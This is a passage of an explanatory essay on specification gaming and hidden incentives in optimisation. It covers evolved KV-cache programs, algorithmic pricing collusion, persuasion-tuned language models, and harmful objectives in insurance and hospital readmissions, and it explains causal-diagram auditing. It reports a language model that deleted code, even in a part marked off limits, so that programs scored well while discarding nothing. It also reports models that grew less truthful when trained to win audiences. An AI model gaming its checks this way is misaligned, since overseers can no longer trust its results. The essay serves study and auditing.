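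Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest numbers in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. A language model caches intermediate results for all the text it has read, and with long documents this cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. The team evolved small programs that decide which cache entries to discard, and scored them by the model's accuracy on a long-text test.

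Two of four runs produced programs that scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model that kept its whole cache. The programs were supposed to discard 88% of the entries, so the team found the scores suspicious and checked, and found that no entries had been discarded. Each program arranged the entries so that the most important came last, and should then have returned only those. The language model had deleted the five characters of code that cut off the rest, and nothing checked the length of the result. With that code restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, below the 69.2 of an existing hand-designed method.

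One would expect this from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Saving memory reduces accuracy, and the score measured only accuracy, so the memory saved fell to zero, its lowest possible value.

A later run of 1,500 rounds made the same deletion, this time in a part of the program that comments marked as off limits but no software protected. By round 1,073 the run had found a genuine program that scored 90.7, but the search later replaced it with one that kept everything and scored 95.6.

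Running such a search for longer or with more candidates does not help. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves this for a simple model of evolution. Each individual chooses one of two actions. In every generation one action succeeds, and only those who chose it have offspring. A population grows fastest in the long run if the share choosing each action equals that action's chance of success.

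Suppose each action succeeds half the time, but a faulty evaluator scores variants as if the first succeeded 80% of the time. The search will move the population towards an 80/20 split. If successful individuals have m offspring each, the typical growth factor per generation at that split is m√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4m, a fifth less than the 0.5m of an even split. Trying more variants gets the population to the wrong split sooner, while the evaluator's scores keep improving. In the model, natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

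### How often this happens

These accounts can't show how often searches gain from what their score leaves out. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. They think a mismatch between the score and the researcher's intention is probably the most common way evolutionary searches surprise people, but this claim covers only surprises, and no one counted the searches that went as planned. The cache experiment gives a figure of two runs out of four, but only for one scoring program with one particular flaw.

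The collections also contain only cases that somebody noticed. Feldt and the cache team were suspicious because their scores were too good. In other cases, such as the empty list and the hallucinating player, someone looked at the output and found it absurd. The insurer's 7.4% saving is plausible, and a policy that refuses to pay for one drug looks like any other policy, so such a case would be unlikely to reach a collection even if it were common. But the collections would also look the same if no such cases existed.

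### Pricing algorithms

Research on pricing software is more systematic, and here the harm falls on customers, whom the score leaves out. In a well-known simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020), two programs set prices for competing firms, each with its own firm's profit as the objective. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, p) of the long-run profit from charging price p in situation s. The situation here was the prices that both firms had charged in the previous round. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

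Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit the program has just made, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the prices p′ it could charge next. α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Although nobody told the programs to cooperate, their prices settled above the competitive level.

Calvano and colleagues thought that the programs had learned to retaliate against each other's price cuts, making undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the simulation and then tested the finished policies with learning switched off. Prices were still high, but the tests did not support the retaliation explanation. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try undercutting, even though it would be profitable.

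High prices can arise from much simpler methods. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that estimate demand from data with a flawed model and then charge the best price according to that estimate. This simple form of inference-based optimisation pushes prices above the competitive level without any threats or punishment.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. Two firms sell similar goods that cost nothing to make. Each sells 100 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If both firms know this, competition brings their prices to about $33. But suppose each firm ignores its rival's price when it estimates demand, and the two prices have always moved together. In the data, each firm loses only one sale, not two, for each $1 increase in its price, because its rival's matching increase sends one customer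 back. Each firm therefore concludes that it sells 100 − p units and that its best price is $50, the same price a cartel would charge.

The rival's price is a confounder, and nothing in the data corrects the mistake because each firm sells 50 units at $50, as its model predicts. Each earns $2,500 instead of about $2,222. Either firm could earn about $2,813 by cutting its price to $37.50, but its model predicts no gain from doing so. The extra profit comes from customers, who pay 50% more.

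Not every pricing algorithm learns to charge more than the competitive price. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison between two versions of Q-learning in a simplified market. Prices became competitive when the programs learned after each round what every possible price would have earned, but ended up higher when they learned only what their own price had earned. Most of the simulations also involve just two firms, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, both in theory and in laboratory experiments.

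*Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites evidence from real markets, including a 2024 study of German petrol retailers that looked at local markets with two firms. Margins rose after both firms had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had just made a firm better at setting prices, a single adopter should have gained as well, so the pattern suggests that the rise came from how the two programs interacted. Musolff (2022) found repricing patterns on Amazon that were consistent with unspoken collusion. Neither finding shows what the software had learned. The petrol study relied on comparing firms, and a retailer that looked only at its own accounts would have seen higher margins and no sign of a problem.

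### Models tuned for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience and measured whether the models became less truthful. The three tasks were writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, each chose the one they preferred. The model then trained on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

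The score did not include truthfulness, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Afterwards a different model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source and flagged false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50% of contests against its untrained version. The sales and election figures in the paper's abstract combine results from different models or training methods.

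| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased for both models. Nine of the ten measures got worse. The exception was the accuracy of Llama's social media posts, which improved along with their popularity.

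The percentage increase makes the sales result look stronger than it is. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation means about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23 across 1,024 test products. The change in Qwen's social media posts is much harder to dismiss, with about 49 false posts instead of 17. In one example, a post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, when the news article said at least 78.

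It is less clear that the falsehoods won the contests. Qwen's pitches became more misleading while its sales hardly moved, which suggests that some of the deception was a by-product of training. Removing the false claims from the winning messages and rerunning the contests would show whether those claims were needed to win. The falsehoods would be a side effect, like the vase, if the messages still won, but a reason for the wins, like the insurer's deaths, if the messages started losing.

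El and Zou checked whether the gain in persuasion carried over to real people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among the simulated customers.

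## Checking the objective for ways that harm can raise the score

An auditor can make the first check before anyone runs a search. The check requires the full written objective and people who know what the policy would do to those it affects. Because the auditor doesn't need to see the winning policy, the check works the same way for a genetic algorithm, a surrogate model or a committee using a spreadsheet.

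### Listing who is affected and what counts

The auditor first lists the people the policy could affect. For the insurer, they are the patients who take the drug, their families, the other members, and the doctors and hospitals that would treat the patients if they got worse. Beside each group, the auditor writes what would count as harm to them, such as an earlier death, pain or debt.

The objective needs more detail than "total payouts". It needs to specify which payments count and for whom, when the counting starts and stops, whether a dollar paid in ten years counts for less than a dollar paid now, and how to treat someone who drops out halfway. In the insurer's formula, a member who dies in year two adds nothing to the total for years three, four and five, just like a member who stays alive and never needs a doctor.

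Dividing by the number of members may not fix this. Suppose a plan has 100 members with the illness from the earlier example and 900 healthy members, who cost $5,000 a year each and do not die. Over five years, the plan pays an average of $6,675 per member per year if it covers the drug and $6,585 if it doesn't. Each sick member costs more per year without the drug, but the average falls because more sick members die, and they cost far more than healthy ones.

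### Drawing the diagram

The auditor then draws a causal influence diagram to connect the policy to the objective. This is a graph of decisions, events and the objective, in which arrows stand for causal influence. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw decisions as rectangles, the objective as an octagon and everything else as circles. An arrow from one event to another means that changing the first from outside could change the second. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. The arrows must not form a loop, and they have no numbers attached.

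Deaths belong on the insurer's diagram, even though the objective doesn't mention them, because they change how many years of care the insurer pays for. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026), which sets out a method for building such diagrams, points out that a variable with no value of its own may still matter through its effects.

Three paths then lead from the decision to the payouts. The example gives enough figures to calculate the monetary effect of each path, which an auditor of a real system could rarely do at this stage. The first two rows assume that survival stays at the level it would have with the drug, and the third adds the effect of the extra deaths.

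| Path from denial to payouts | Effect on five-year payouts per member |
|---|---|
| Denial → drug spending → payouts | −$13,847 |
| Denial → worse illness → more hospital care → payouts | +$18,463 |
| Denial → worse illness → earlier deaths → fewer years of care → payouts | −$12,494 |
| All three together | −$7,878 |

The second and third paths both run through harm to patients. On the second, the harm costs the insurer money, so this path favours policies that keep the drug. Only the third is a harmful path, because the harm improves the score. The auditor therefore has to mark whether each path raises or lowers the score, as well as follow the arrows.

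### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned this kind of reading into a definition and a theorem. They wanted to know when a system that optimises an objective has a reason to influence some variable X as a means to a better score. Take the best policy, and some alternative decision d. Now imagine that the best policy stays in force, but X alone takes the value it would have had under d. Call the resulting score U with X set by d, written U_{X_d}. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if

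E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both averages are taken under the best policy and given what the decision-maker knows at the time. If several policies tie for best, the inequality has to hold for all of them.

The insurer's best policy over five years is to deny the drug. Here, X is the pattern of deaths and d is covering the drug. Denial costs $98,282 per member with the deaths that occur under denial, but $110,776 with the deaths that would have occurred under coverage. Because these costs differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on deaths.

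The theorem lets an auditor check the graph instead of doing this arithmetic. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the objective. "Admits" means that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create the incentive. An auditor who has only the arrows can therefore rule out the incentive when there is no such chain, but can't confirm it when there is one.

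Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts can affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the system may gain by changing the user. For instance, emotional users may be easier to predict. An earlier test by Everitt and colleagues flagged anything that influences the objective, even if the decision can't affect it. In the insurer's case, it would have flagged the members' ages when they joined. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) concluded in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this earlier test overstated what shapes a policy.

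The current test can still flag a policy that hurts nobody. Over two years, the insurer's cheapest option is to cover the drug, at $45,080 per member. If the same members still died at the higher rate, the cost would be $43,700, so deaths save the insurer money even though the other paths outweigh that saving. This incentive still matters because a longer horizon or a cheaper hospital contract could change which policy costs least. The test can also miss harm. Lehman's robot breaks the vase even though no arrow leads from the vase to the score. The auditor should therefore check any listed harm that no path connects to the score as a possible side effect.

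Some variables are harder to classify as harm than death is. Political beliefs, for example, have no agreed ranking from better to worse. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a variable "delicate" if it is both hard to write a good score for and easy to damage on purpose. They propose a path-specific objective, which leaves out gains made through such a variable. An auditor only needs to mark any path that runs through a delicate variable.

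### Lower lifetime costs for people who die younger

Health economists have modelled something like the insurer's third path. *Lifetime Medical Costs of Obesity* (van Baal, Polder and colleagues, 2008) used mostly Dutch data to simulate three groups of 1,000 people from the age of 20 until everyone had died. One group smoked and had a normal weight, one was obese and never smoked, and one neither smoked nor was obese.

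| Group | Years left at age 20 | Lifetime health costs | Part due to other diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy-living | 64.4 | €281,000 | €236,000 |
| Obese | 59.9 | €250,000 | €195,000 |
| Smoking | 57.4 | €220,000 | €172,000 |

"Other diseases" are those the model did not link to smoking or weight. Healthy people cost more to treat for these diseases because they live long enough to get them, and this accounts for the whole gap in lifetime costs between them and smokers. At any given age, a smoker costs more than a healthy person. But smokers cost less per year lived, about €3,800 against €4,400, because they miss so many of the expensive years at the end of life. An auditor who saw only this average would conclude that smokers need less care.

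*The health care costs of smoking* (1997) had reached a similar result with life tables, also for the Netherlands. At a given age, smokers' costs were up to 40% higher than nonsmokers'. But if nobody smoked, the population's costs would be 7% higher among men and 4% higher among women than in the actual mix of smokers and nonsmokers. The Independent reported lifetime costs from this work of $72,700 for men who smoked and $83,400 for men who didn't.

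Neither team recommended letting people smoke, and van Baal and colleagues call obesity prevention a potentially cost-effective way to improve health. In a commentary published alongside their work, *Does Preventing Obesity Lead to Reduced Health-Care Costs?*, McPherson (2008) objected to counting earlier death as a saving. McPherson also pointed out that an obese population costs more than a lean one of the same age and sex. An objective of minimising lifetime spending would reward a search for dropping a stop-smoking programme. Comparing costs between people of the same age would remove that reward.

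The result doesn't hold everywhere. *Impact of Healthy Lifestyle Factors on Life Expectancy*, a nationwide cohort study, estimated lifetime costs of $60,395 for smokers and $58,821 for nonsmokers. People at a healthy weight cost $53,336, compared with $62,474 for everyone else. Early death presumably reduces costs here too, by ending the need for care, but the extra cost of illness outweighs that saving. An auditor can reuse the causal paths found in one health system when checking another, but can't assume the net effect will be the same.

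### The Czech smoking report

*Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic* (November 2000), a report by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little for the Czech branch of the tobacco company Philip Morris, counted savings from early deaths as a benefit to the state. It estimated that smoking had left the state 5,815 million crowns better off in 1999. The savings from early deaths came to 1,193 million crowns, made up of 968 million on health care, 196 million on pensions and 28 million on housing for the elderly.

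The report became public in 2001 and caused widespread disgust. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the Czech public health leader Eva Kralikova said that by its logic the government should "kill all people on the day of their retirement". An optimiser whose only objective was to cut pension costs would do roughly that, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies the same outcome. The company apologised that July for what it called a "complete and unacceptable disregard of basic human values", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris Apologizes for Smokers Report*.

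The savings from deaths were a small part of the sum. Taxes on tobacco brought in 20,270 million crowns, so the balance would have been positive without any savings from deaths, as the consultants noted. They also counted 1,367 million crowns of income tax that the state lost because smokers died early. By the report's own figures, the deaths cost the state about 174 million crowns more than they saved. Early deaths therefore improved the score through savings and worsened it through lost tax, and much of the outrage was about the savings, which were the smaller effect.

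The overall figure may also have been wrong. *Critique of the Philip Morris study of the cost of smoking* found that correcting one of its errors turned a gain of $150 million a year into a loss of at least $373 million. The consultants had also compared one year's taxes with one year's costs, although they knew that smoking can cause illness up to 30 years later.

Critics could attack the Czech report because it listed the savings from early death separately in a table. An automated search with the same objective would have used the same savings but returned only the total. Governments sometimes make this kind of calculation less conspicuously. The R Street Institute's *The surprising economic effects of smoking and quitting* describes a US Congressional Budget Office estimate that a higher cigarette tax would save the health programmes Medicaid and Medicare about $810 million between 2013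 and 2021. The tax would also raise spending on retirement benefits and related payments by about $150 million. Because the estimate shows this increase separately, a reader can decide not to count it against the tax.

### Patients who die cannot be readmitted

When an objective counts unwanted events instead of money, harm can improve the score by making those events impossible. Suppose a hospital is scored on the share of patients who come back within 30 days of going home, where lower is better. A patient who dies at home on day five counts as a success. Statisticians call death a competing event in this case because it rules out the event being counted. The same problem applies to scores based on complaints, repeat claims, relapses or missed appointments.

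Since October 2012, the US government has fined hospitals for high readmission rates. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which it announced in 2010, began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia among older people on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, puts the fines at about $500 million a year. Gupta (2020), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, gives the penalty rate as

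(1/B) Σ max(0, r_k − 1) · b_k,

summed over the conditions k. Here r_k is the hospital's readmissions for a condition relative to the number expected, b_k is what Medicare pays it for that condition, and B is its total payment base. The results of a three-year period set the rate. Nothing in the formula represents deaths.

An auditor would draw at least three paths to a lower readmission penalty. A hospital can treat patients better, so that fewer relapse. It can turn returning patients away, or keep them in the emergency department without admitting them. Patients can also die after discharge. If a patient dies because the hospital turned them away, the refusal has already improved the score, and the death is a side effect. But if the patient dies at home before trying to return, the death itself prevents the readmission.

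Researchers dispute whether the programme has raised mortality. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. Among heart failure patients, the share who died within 30 days of discharge was already rising before the programme, by 0.27 percentage points from one period to the next. It rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and 0.52 points after the fines began. For pneumonia, the corresponding rises were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. Most of the increase came from patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning people away. Heart attack deaths, however, fell after the announcement.

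HCPLive's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increases Mortality in Heart Failure Patients* reports similar evidence from a registry of heart failure patients. After adjustment, readmissions within 30 days fell from 20% before the programme to 18.4% once the fines were in force, while deaths rose from 7.2% to 8.6% within 30 days and from 31.3% to 36.3% within a year.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) examined much the same Medicare population month by month and reached a different conclusion. It found that heart failure deaths after discharge began to climb in 2007, three years before the announcement. The rate of increase was 0.004 points a month before the announcement, 0.010 after it and 0.006 once the fines began, and neither change was statistically significant. Readmissions, by contrast, turned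 sharply downwards in 2010. The paper's tables also show that the decline in deaths inside hospital slowed after the announcement for heart attacks and heart failure, which fits its conclusion less well.

The studies disagree partly because they start counting deaths at different points. In the unadjusted data of Khera and colleagues, the pneumonia death rate in hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0% between 2006 and 2014, while the rate in the month after discharge rose from 7.6% to 8.6%. The combined rate hardly changed, at about 13.2%. It looks as though some patients who would once have died in hospital were dying soon after leaving it. That would also explain why Wadhera and colleagues found no significant rise linked to the fines when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission. For heart failure, the combined rate rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, but the patients also got sicker over those years.

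Both teams compared time periods, and many other things changed between 2006 and 2014. Gupta instead compared hospitals that faced stronger penalties with hospitals that faced weaker ones. The published version, Gupta (2021), attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalty and finds that heart attack deaths also fell. Better treatment accounts for about half of the effect. An earlier draft of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* put the declines at 5% for readmissions and 3% for deaths within 30 days. These results are good evidence against harm to heart attack patients, and Wadhera and colleagues had also found no harm in that group. Whether heart failure patients were harmed is harder to settle, and *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality* (2023) still described the wider debate as ongoing.

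Deaths at home can't have produced most of the fall in readmissions. Even if we take the registry's figure of 1.4 extra deaths per 100 patients at face value, and assume that the patients who died would otherwise have returned at the usual rate of 20%, their deaths removed only about 0.3 readmissions per 100, out of a fall of 1.6. Refusing admission could have had a much larger effect, and the cardiologist Gregg Fonarow told The Hospitalist that hospitals were doing it because they feared the penalty. He also said that Medicare's fines for readmissions were 15 times as high as those for deaths. An auditor who looked only at the readmission formula would have missed the smaller fines for deaths.

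### Where the horizon stops

The time horizon determines which arrows the diagram contains. Over a single year, no arrow leads from the insurer's extra deaths to its payouts, so the incentive disappears. *MONA* (2025) uses the same graphical test to prove a general version of this result for systems that learn by trial and error. An ordinary system has an incentive to control every later state that affects its reward, but a system trained only on each step's immediate result, plus an overseer's approval of that step, has no incentive to control what happens at later steps.

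Shortening the horizon also removes benefits that arrive late. In the Dutch smoking and obesity simulation, prevention saved money for roughly the first 50 years and cost money afterwards. For the whole Dutch population, with its many older smokers, the 1997 study put the crossover at 15 years. Van Baal and colleagues note that an earlier American analysis had found obesity more expensive over a lifetime, which they attribute partly to its stopping at age 85. Discounting has a similar effect. In their model, smoking prevention saves money at discount rates of at least 5.7% a year and costs money at 3% or 4%. Someone in a finance department probably chooses the rate without considering that it can affect who lives.

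The UK's system for allocating livers shows how a time cut-off can disadvantage people even when harm has no way to raise the score. In 2018 the transplant service introduced a score that estimates how much longer each adult on the waiting list would live with a new liver than without one. The score counted only the next five years. Most recipients, young or old, survive most of those five years, so the score depended heavily on how soon a patient was likely to die without the operation. Younger patients tend to survive longer while they wait, so many scored below older patients, even though a transplant might have given them decades more life.

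In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 2.5 without and 4.2 with. The older patient gets the liver because the five-year benefit is 1.7 years, compared with 1.1 for the younger patient. Suppose the younger patient could expect to live 30 years in total with the transplant and six without it, a benefit of 24 years, and the older patient 12 and three, a benefit of nine. The five-year score didn't count survival after year five, so this difference didn't affect who got the liver.

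Lifetime benefit isn't necessarily the right objective, because it would put older patients at the back of almost every queue, and forecasts over 30 years are much less reliable than forecasts over five. But the people who chose a five-year horizon also chose, perhaps without meaning to, how much a young patient's later life should count. An auditor can show the effect of that choice by ranking a few typical patients at several horizons and noting where the order changes.

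### Paths that nobody draws

All of this depends on the diagram being right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, and that it can't compare the strength of different incentives or handle relationships that change over time. They add that many of the arrows follow directly from how the designers built the system, as the arrow from payments to payouts does. The arrow from a refused prescription to a death three years later follows much less directly from the design, so someone with medical knowledge has to supply it.

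An auditor can also lower the risk by working backwards from each harm on the list, asking how the score would change if the harm occurred and nothing else changed. For example, would payouts fall if a member died, or would the readmission rate fall if a discharged patient died? This check takes a few minutes with the scoring formula, and it finds the link from a harm to the score even when nobody can explain how the policy would cause the harm. It would have caught the insurer and readmission cases, as well as the pension savings in the Czech report. It misses harms that affect the score only through several steps, and any that aren't on the list.

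Thompson's circuit is a warning about both, because some of its cells affected the output although no wire connected them to it. An engineer who drew the diagram from the wiring would have concluded that they had no effect. In social systems, the connection missing from the diagram is usually human behaviour. Robert Yeh, who worked on the readmissions study with Wadhera, said in AJMC's *HRRP May Have Done More Harm for Patients With Heart Failure* that "we can't always predict the consequences of applying external incentives to medical care".

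Data can supply some of the arrows that experts forget. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three sources for a causal diagram: a standard template, prior knowledge, and an algorithm that infers the structure from data. But such an algorithm can't draw an arrow to an event that the data don't contain. If the insurer's files show only that a member's claims stopped, the diagram will have no variable for whether the member died.

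## Checking which hidden gains a search method can reach

A harmful path on the auditor's diagram affects the policy only if the search can find it. To judge whether it could, the auditor needs to know over what period the search compares policies and whether a policy's effects on the population change that policy's later score. The auditor also needs to know whether the simulator or data include the harm, and how many different policies the search tries.

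### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the score. It is revealed to a learning program if the program would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the program behaves that way. A causal influence diagram can show that an incentive may be present, but whether it is revealed depends on the learning method.

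They study auto-induced distributional shift, in which a program's own outputs change the data it receives later. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Such shifts can also be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. The insurer's policy causes a shift too, because denying the drug changes which members are still alive to make claims.

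Good behaviour doesn't show that an incentive is hidden from a program, because the program may still be too weak, or have had too little training, to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", which are problems so simple that a program should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Two tests with a hidden way to score better

In the prediction test, a program guesses two random numbers each round and tries to keep its squared error low. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round.

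Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A program that always guesses 0 has an average total error of 2 per round. A program that instead guesses just over 0.5 for the second number raises its error on that number to about 1.25, but its error on the first disappears from the next round onwards. Its total error falls to about 1.25 because it has made its own task easier, which means it fails the test.

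An insurer's cost forecasts could create the same incentive. A member who has died costs $0 a year, which is easy to predict. If the forecasts influence care and dead members stay in the data, a forecast that leads to a death makes later forecasts more accurate.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program that always defects gets −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The program is meant to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as a failure because it means that training has found the gain in later rounds, which it was not supposed to reach.

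Ordinary gradient training passed both tests almost every time. After each round, it adjusts the program in the direction that would have improved that round's result. A high guess for the second number makes the current round worse, and so does cooperating. The benefit comes a round later, when the adjustment no longer links it to the move that caused it.

### How selection brings the hidden gain within reach

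Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which researchers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many copies of a program, called learners, side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it scores all the learners and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything the best ones have learned. It then changes the settings at random and continues. Each learner's training is the inner loop, and the copying is the outer loop.

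The outer loop compared learners by the same performance measure, their error or reward in the last step of the interval. Yet with large populations, the learners often failed both tests.

They failed because each learner's earlier moves create the conditions it faces later. A learner that has been cooperating gets 0 in the last step, while one that has been defecting gets −0.5. The outer loop copies the cooperator, even though the inner loop keeps pushing it towards defection.

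Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the new defector also earns 0.5, but the original one drops to −0.5. If we continue the example by hand, both defectors earn −0.5 one round later, while the three cooperators still earn 0. The outer loop then copies cooperators over defectors, and within a few rounds all five cooperate again.

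Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate a lot. They were also more common with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy.

Learners failed even with an interval of a single step, when the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the inner loop's. Two further experiments help explain this. One used a different outer-loop algorithm, which added up rewards over the whole interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, so in that experiment the longer horizon revealed the incentive.

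The other experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, the method from the pricing simulations, with no weight on future rewards. Because the program usually repeats its last move, it mostly experiences cooperating right after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and defecting right after defecting, when the reward is −0.5. The previous move confounds the comparison, so cooperating can look as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs the program kept cooperating most of the time, and some runs still showed this after 50,000 steps. These failures required a contrived starting point, without which the program always learned to defect.

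These tests show that selection can reveal a gain that the inner training hides. But the programs had only one or two adjustable numbers, so the tests give little evidence of how often this happens in large systems. An auditor can still use the idea by running the insurer's own search code on a small invented problem with a planted delayed gain. If the search finds that gain, the auditor should assume that it can find real ones of the same kind.

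### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on an article. Showing readers a topic increases their interest in it. Readers also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them.

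The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. The experiment ran 20 copies at a time, with and without population-based training, and repeated this 20 times. The outer loop selected copies for accuracy every ten steps.

With selection, accuracy improved faster, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader.

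A better recommender might change its readers more for reasons unrelated to selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with selection caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive, so an auditor who tests a weak early version of a system may wrongly clear the final one.

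The simulation is weaker evidence than the unit tests. It made readers change by design, and Krueger and colleagues call it an "extremely crude representation of reality". The pattern also depended on the settings, appearing when the reader types started out about equally common and the readership could change faster than individual interests.

### How far ahead the comparison reaches

The closest recent work examines the parts of these experiments separately. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) used simulated robots to study the interval between rounds of copying. They found that copying too often makes the search favour short-term gains. For example, it favours low learning rates, which bring quick gains but leave less room to find something better later. They address this by running several groups of learners with different intervals,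 the longest 50 times the shortest, and letting good solutions move between groups.

In the unit tests, short intervals revealed more of the delayed gain because it comes only one step later, so frequent copying spreads it quickly. But in the robot tasks, the benefit of a higher learning rate can take much longer than the interval to appear, and the outer loop may discard the learner before it does.

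The insurer's case is more like the robot tasks. Denying the drug costs more at first, so an insurer that replaced its worst models every year might well drop a model that did this, while an insurer that waited three years would keep it.

A genetic algorithm has no inner loop to limit which gains it can reach. As Lehman notes, it scores a candidate on its entire evaluation, not step by step. If the simulation runs for five years, any gain within those five years counts toward the candidate's score.

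A program can also optimise for long-term results while appearing to make one small decision at a time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses recommenders that pick the item with the best predicted long-term result, such as total viewing time in a session, and then retrain on the outcomes. Each retraining estimates the long-term results of the current policy, and each new choice improves on that policy. Repeating these two steps is a standard way to find the best long-run policy, and it works if the estimates are accurate enough. In practice they may not be, and users' behaviour keeps changing.

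The effective horizon of such a system is the longest period over which it predicts results. If the insurer's software approves one prescription at a time but always picks the option with the lowest predicted three-year cost, its horizon is three years.

Checking only a very short and a very long horizon can miss a problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* includes an invented example in which influencing a person improves the score only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

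### Whether a policy's effects return to its own score

A policy can gain from changing the population only if the search later scores it on the changed population. If the insurer tests policies by replaying last year's claims, it scores every policy on the same list of members, and nobody on the list dies because of the policy being tested.

Short live trials have a similar limit. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) points out that different kinds of users leave a service at different rates. A short trial scores a new algorithm on the current mix of users, which may be quite unlike the mix the algorithm eventually produces. The trial therefore doesn't measure how the algorithm changes who stays, so a search can't use the results to select for that change and auditors can't use them to detect it.

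In a longer trial, the effects feed back into each policy's score if each policy keeps its own group of members. If the insurer instead reassigned members at random every year, the savings from deaths under one policy would be spread across all the policies. A remedy called context swapping is based on this idea.

Bayesian optimisation on live members can credit the wrong policy. It runs trials one after another, so deaths during one trial lower the payouts in the next. If the next policy is similar, which is likely once the search has narrowed, the harmful region of policies still looks good.

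In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that choosing a recommender also means choosing how its users will change. They want designers to estimate those changes before deployment. The insurer could similarly estimate how many members will be alive under each policy.

### Whether the simulator or data include the deaths

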